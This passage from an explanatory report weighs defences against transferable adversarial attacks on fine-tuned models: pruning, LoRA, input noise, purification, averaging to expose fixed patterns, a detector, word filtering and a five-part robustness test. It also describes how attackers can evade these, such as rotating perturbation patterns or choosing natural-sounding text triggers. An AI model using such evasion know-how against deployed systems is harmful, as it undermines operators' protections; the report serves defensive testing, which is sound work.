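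Sheng and colleagues computed these attacks on the provider's original model. They did not test a provider who runs AdaptGuard on similar pictures first.

### Pruning, LoRA and robot policies

Pruning removes the weights that matter least, which might make a network less sensitive to small changes. Zhou and colleagues pruned between 10% and 70% of an encoder's weights and found that AdvEncoder still worked. The Gen-AF study tested pruning on a traffic-sign task. Even removing 60% of the weights weakened the attacks only marginally, and it lowered clean accuracy by nearly 30%. Distillation on its own also failed in that study. The attacks still changed the model's predictions for more than 50% of pictures on average.

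The choice of fine-tuning method can matter more than pruning. *Downstream Transfer Attack* reports that full fine-tuning protected copies of a DINO transformer from the universal attack L4A better than LoRA did. But full fine-tuning made no difference for the MAE transformer and gave little protection against a per-input attack.

LoRA users could train the added weights on perturbed images. The experiments on Gen-AF, ZePAD and AdaptGuard do not show how well this would work, because they use ResNets and adjust the encoder's own weights. With LoRA, a small set of added weights would have to learn both the task and robustness.

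For robot policies, the main threat is a visible patch, which adversarial training on faint perturbations may not protect against. The Gen-AF study reports one hopeful result: when pictures were first distorted, for example by blurring, a classifier trained with Gen-AF recognised more than 90% of traffic signs that carried an AdvEncoder patch. The test used one encoder and digital patches covering 3% of the picture, so it is weak evidence about a patch lying on a robot's table. A second camera might also help if the patch is outside its view, as the attacks on OpenVLA-OFT suggest.

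### Adding noise and cleaning up the input

An operator who cannot retrain the model can alter each input to try to destroy the perturbation. Zhou and colleagues tested this defence against AdvEncoder by adding Gaussian noise. As the noise increased, the model's accuracy fell, but AdvEncoder's perturbation lost only a little of its effect and its patch almost none.

The Gen-AF study tested 19 distortions at five strengths, including noise, blur, fog and JPEG compression. Even at full strength, none brought AdvEncoder's success rate below 40%, and only Gaussian blur brought L4A's success rate below 55%. Fog and snow also lowered clean accuracy by more than 50% on average, even at the lowest strength.

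These success rates may understate the benefit of the distortions, because a strong blur can change a prediction even without an attack. A fair test would compare distorted clean pictures with distorted attacked ones. However, the attacker did not prepare for any distortion, and Xu and Singh's robust patterns show that such preparation can help an attacker a great deal.

Purification is a more elaborate defence that uses a diffusion model, a kind of image generator, to reconstruct a clean picture from the input. Zhou and colleagues left it out because training one takes too much computing power for an ordinary fine-tuner, and because a purifier is suited only to pictures like those it was trained on.

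### Is a fixed pattern easier to detect?

An attacker using a universal perturbation adds the same pattern each time, so averaging many inputs can reveal it. Suppose each pixel varies between pictures with a standard deviation of 60 on the 0–255 scale. The average of 10,000 pictures then has a random error of about 60 / √10,000 = 0.6 at each pixel. If every picture contains the same pattern with values of ±10, the average shifts by 10 in either direction, which is easy to see against a reliable average of clean pictures. The operator could then subtract the pattern from later inputs. Perturbations computed separately for each picture would mostly cancel out in the average.

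The method fails if attacks are rare. If only one picture in 100 contains the pattern, the average shifts by 0.1, which is less than the error at any one pixel. A test that combines many pixels would be more sensitive. The method also works poorly for a fixed camera, because the scene repeats as well as the pattern.

An attacker can also rotate between patterns. With 100 unrelated patterns, the average shift falls to about 10 / √100 = 1. This multiplies the offline computation by up to 100 but adds almost none online, and the attacker can produce different patterns just by shuffling the sample images. The patterns may still share features that a detector could learn, such as the grid in the pathology perturbations.

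ZePAD includes a detector that needs no repetition. It flags a picture when the adversarially trained encoders are more confident than the clean one by at least 0.1. Its accuracy against AdvEncoder averaged 82.5% on CIFAR-10 but 63.9% on house numbers. Even at the higher accuracy, it would raise many false alarms. If it were wrong on 17.5% of both clean and attacked pictures, and 100 of 10,000 pictures were attacked, it would catch about 83 attacks and raise more than 1,700 false alarms.

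People do not necessarily spot a fixed pattern sooner either, as the students who watched the telesurgery recordings showed.

It is also unclear whether a model can learn to ignore a fixed pattern more easily than a changing one. Gen-AF and AdaptGuard both train on per-input perturbations and resist universal ones, so a defender doesn't need to know the pattern in advance. Without a defence, the per-input attack on AdaptGuard's three collections did far more damage than the universal attacks, despite its smaller perturbation budget. With AdaptGuard, the remaining damage was similar, and on Office the GAP perturbation did more than the per-input attack. These results don't support a firm conclusion, because the budgets differed and AdaptGuard had trained on perturbations of exactly the per-input attack's size.

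### Filtering unusual words

For text, an operator can filter out words that do not fit. The filter deletes each word in turn and uses a language model to measure how probable the remaining text is. If the text becomes much more probable, the filter leaves that word out. The triggers from 2022 are good candidates for this filter because they look like scraps of web pages.

Longer triggers are harder to catch this way, since deleting one of five odd words leaves four. The filter may also damage ordinary text, because names, slang and spelling mistakes can look odd to it. An attacker who expects the filter can search for more natural phrases, as LinkPrompt does. But people still found LinkPrompt's phrases unnatural, so a good filter might catch many of them.

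### What a robustness test should include

Someone who wants to know how vulnerable a fine-tuned model is can measure it directly, since the base model is as available to the defender as to the attacker. The experiments suggest five measurements:

1. Clean accuracy, with and without the defence. If the defence trains the encoder, the undefended copy should be fully fine-tuned too. Otherwise the benefit of fine-tuning can hide the cost of the defence.
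2. Accuracy under random noise with the same budget and a similar typical size. For a patch, the control is a random patch of the same size in the same place.
3. Accuracy under universal perturbations computed on the model's own base. One method is not enough, because L4A barely affected some DINO copies that other attacks defeated. Several starting points are also useful, with both the average and the worst result reported.
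4. Accuracy under a per-input attack at the same budget, computed once on the base model and once on the fine-tuned model.
5. Accuracy under an attacker who knows the defence. For adversarial fine-tuning, this attacker repeats the procedure on the base model with public data and attacks the result. For an input filter, the attacker includes the filter in the computation.

Suppose a model's accuracy is 90% on clean pictures, 88% under noise, 60% under the best universal perturbation, 35% under a per-input attack computed on the base model and 5% under one computed on the model itself. The universal perturbation then lowers accuracy by 28 points more than noise does. Computing a new perturbation for each picture lowers it by another 25 points, and a leak of the fine-tuned weights would let an attacker lower it by 30 more. A defence that raises the 60% to 85% but leaves the 35% unchanged protects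 against universal perturbations but not against an attacker who has time to optimise for each input.
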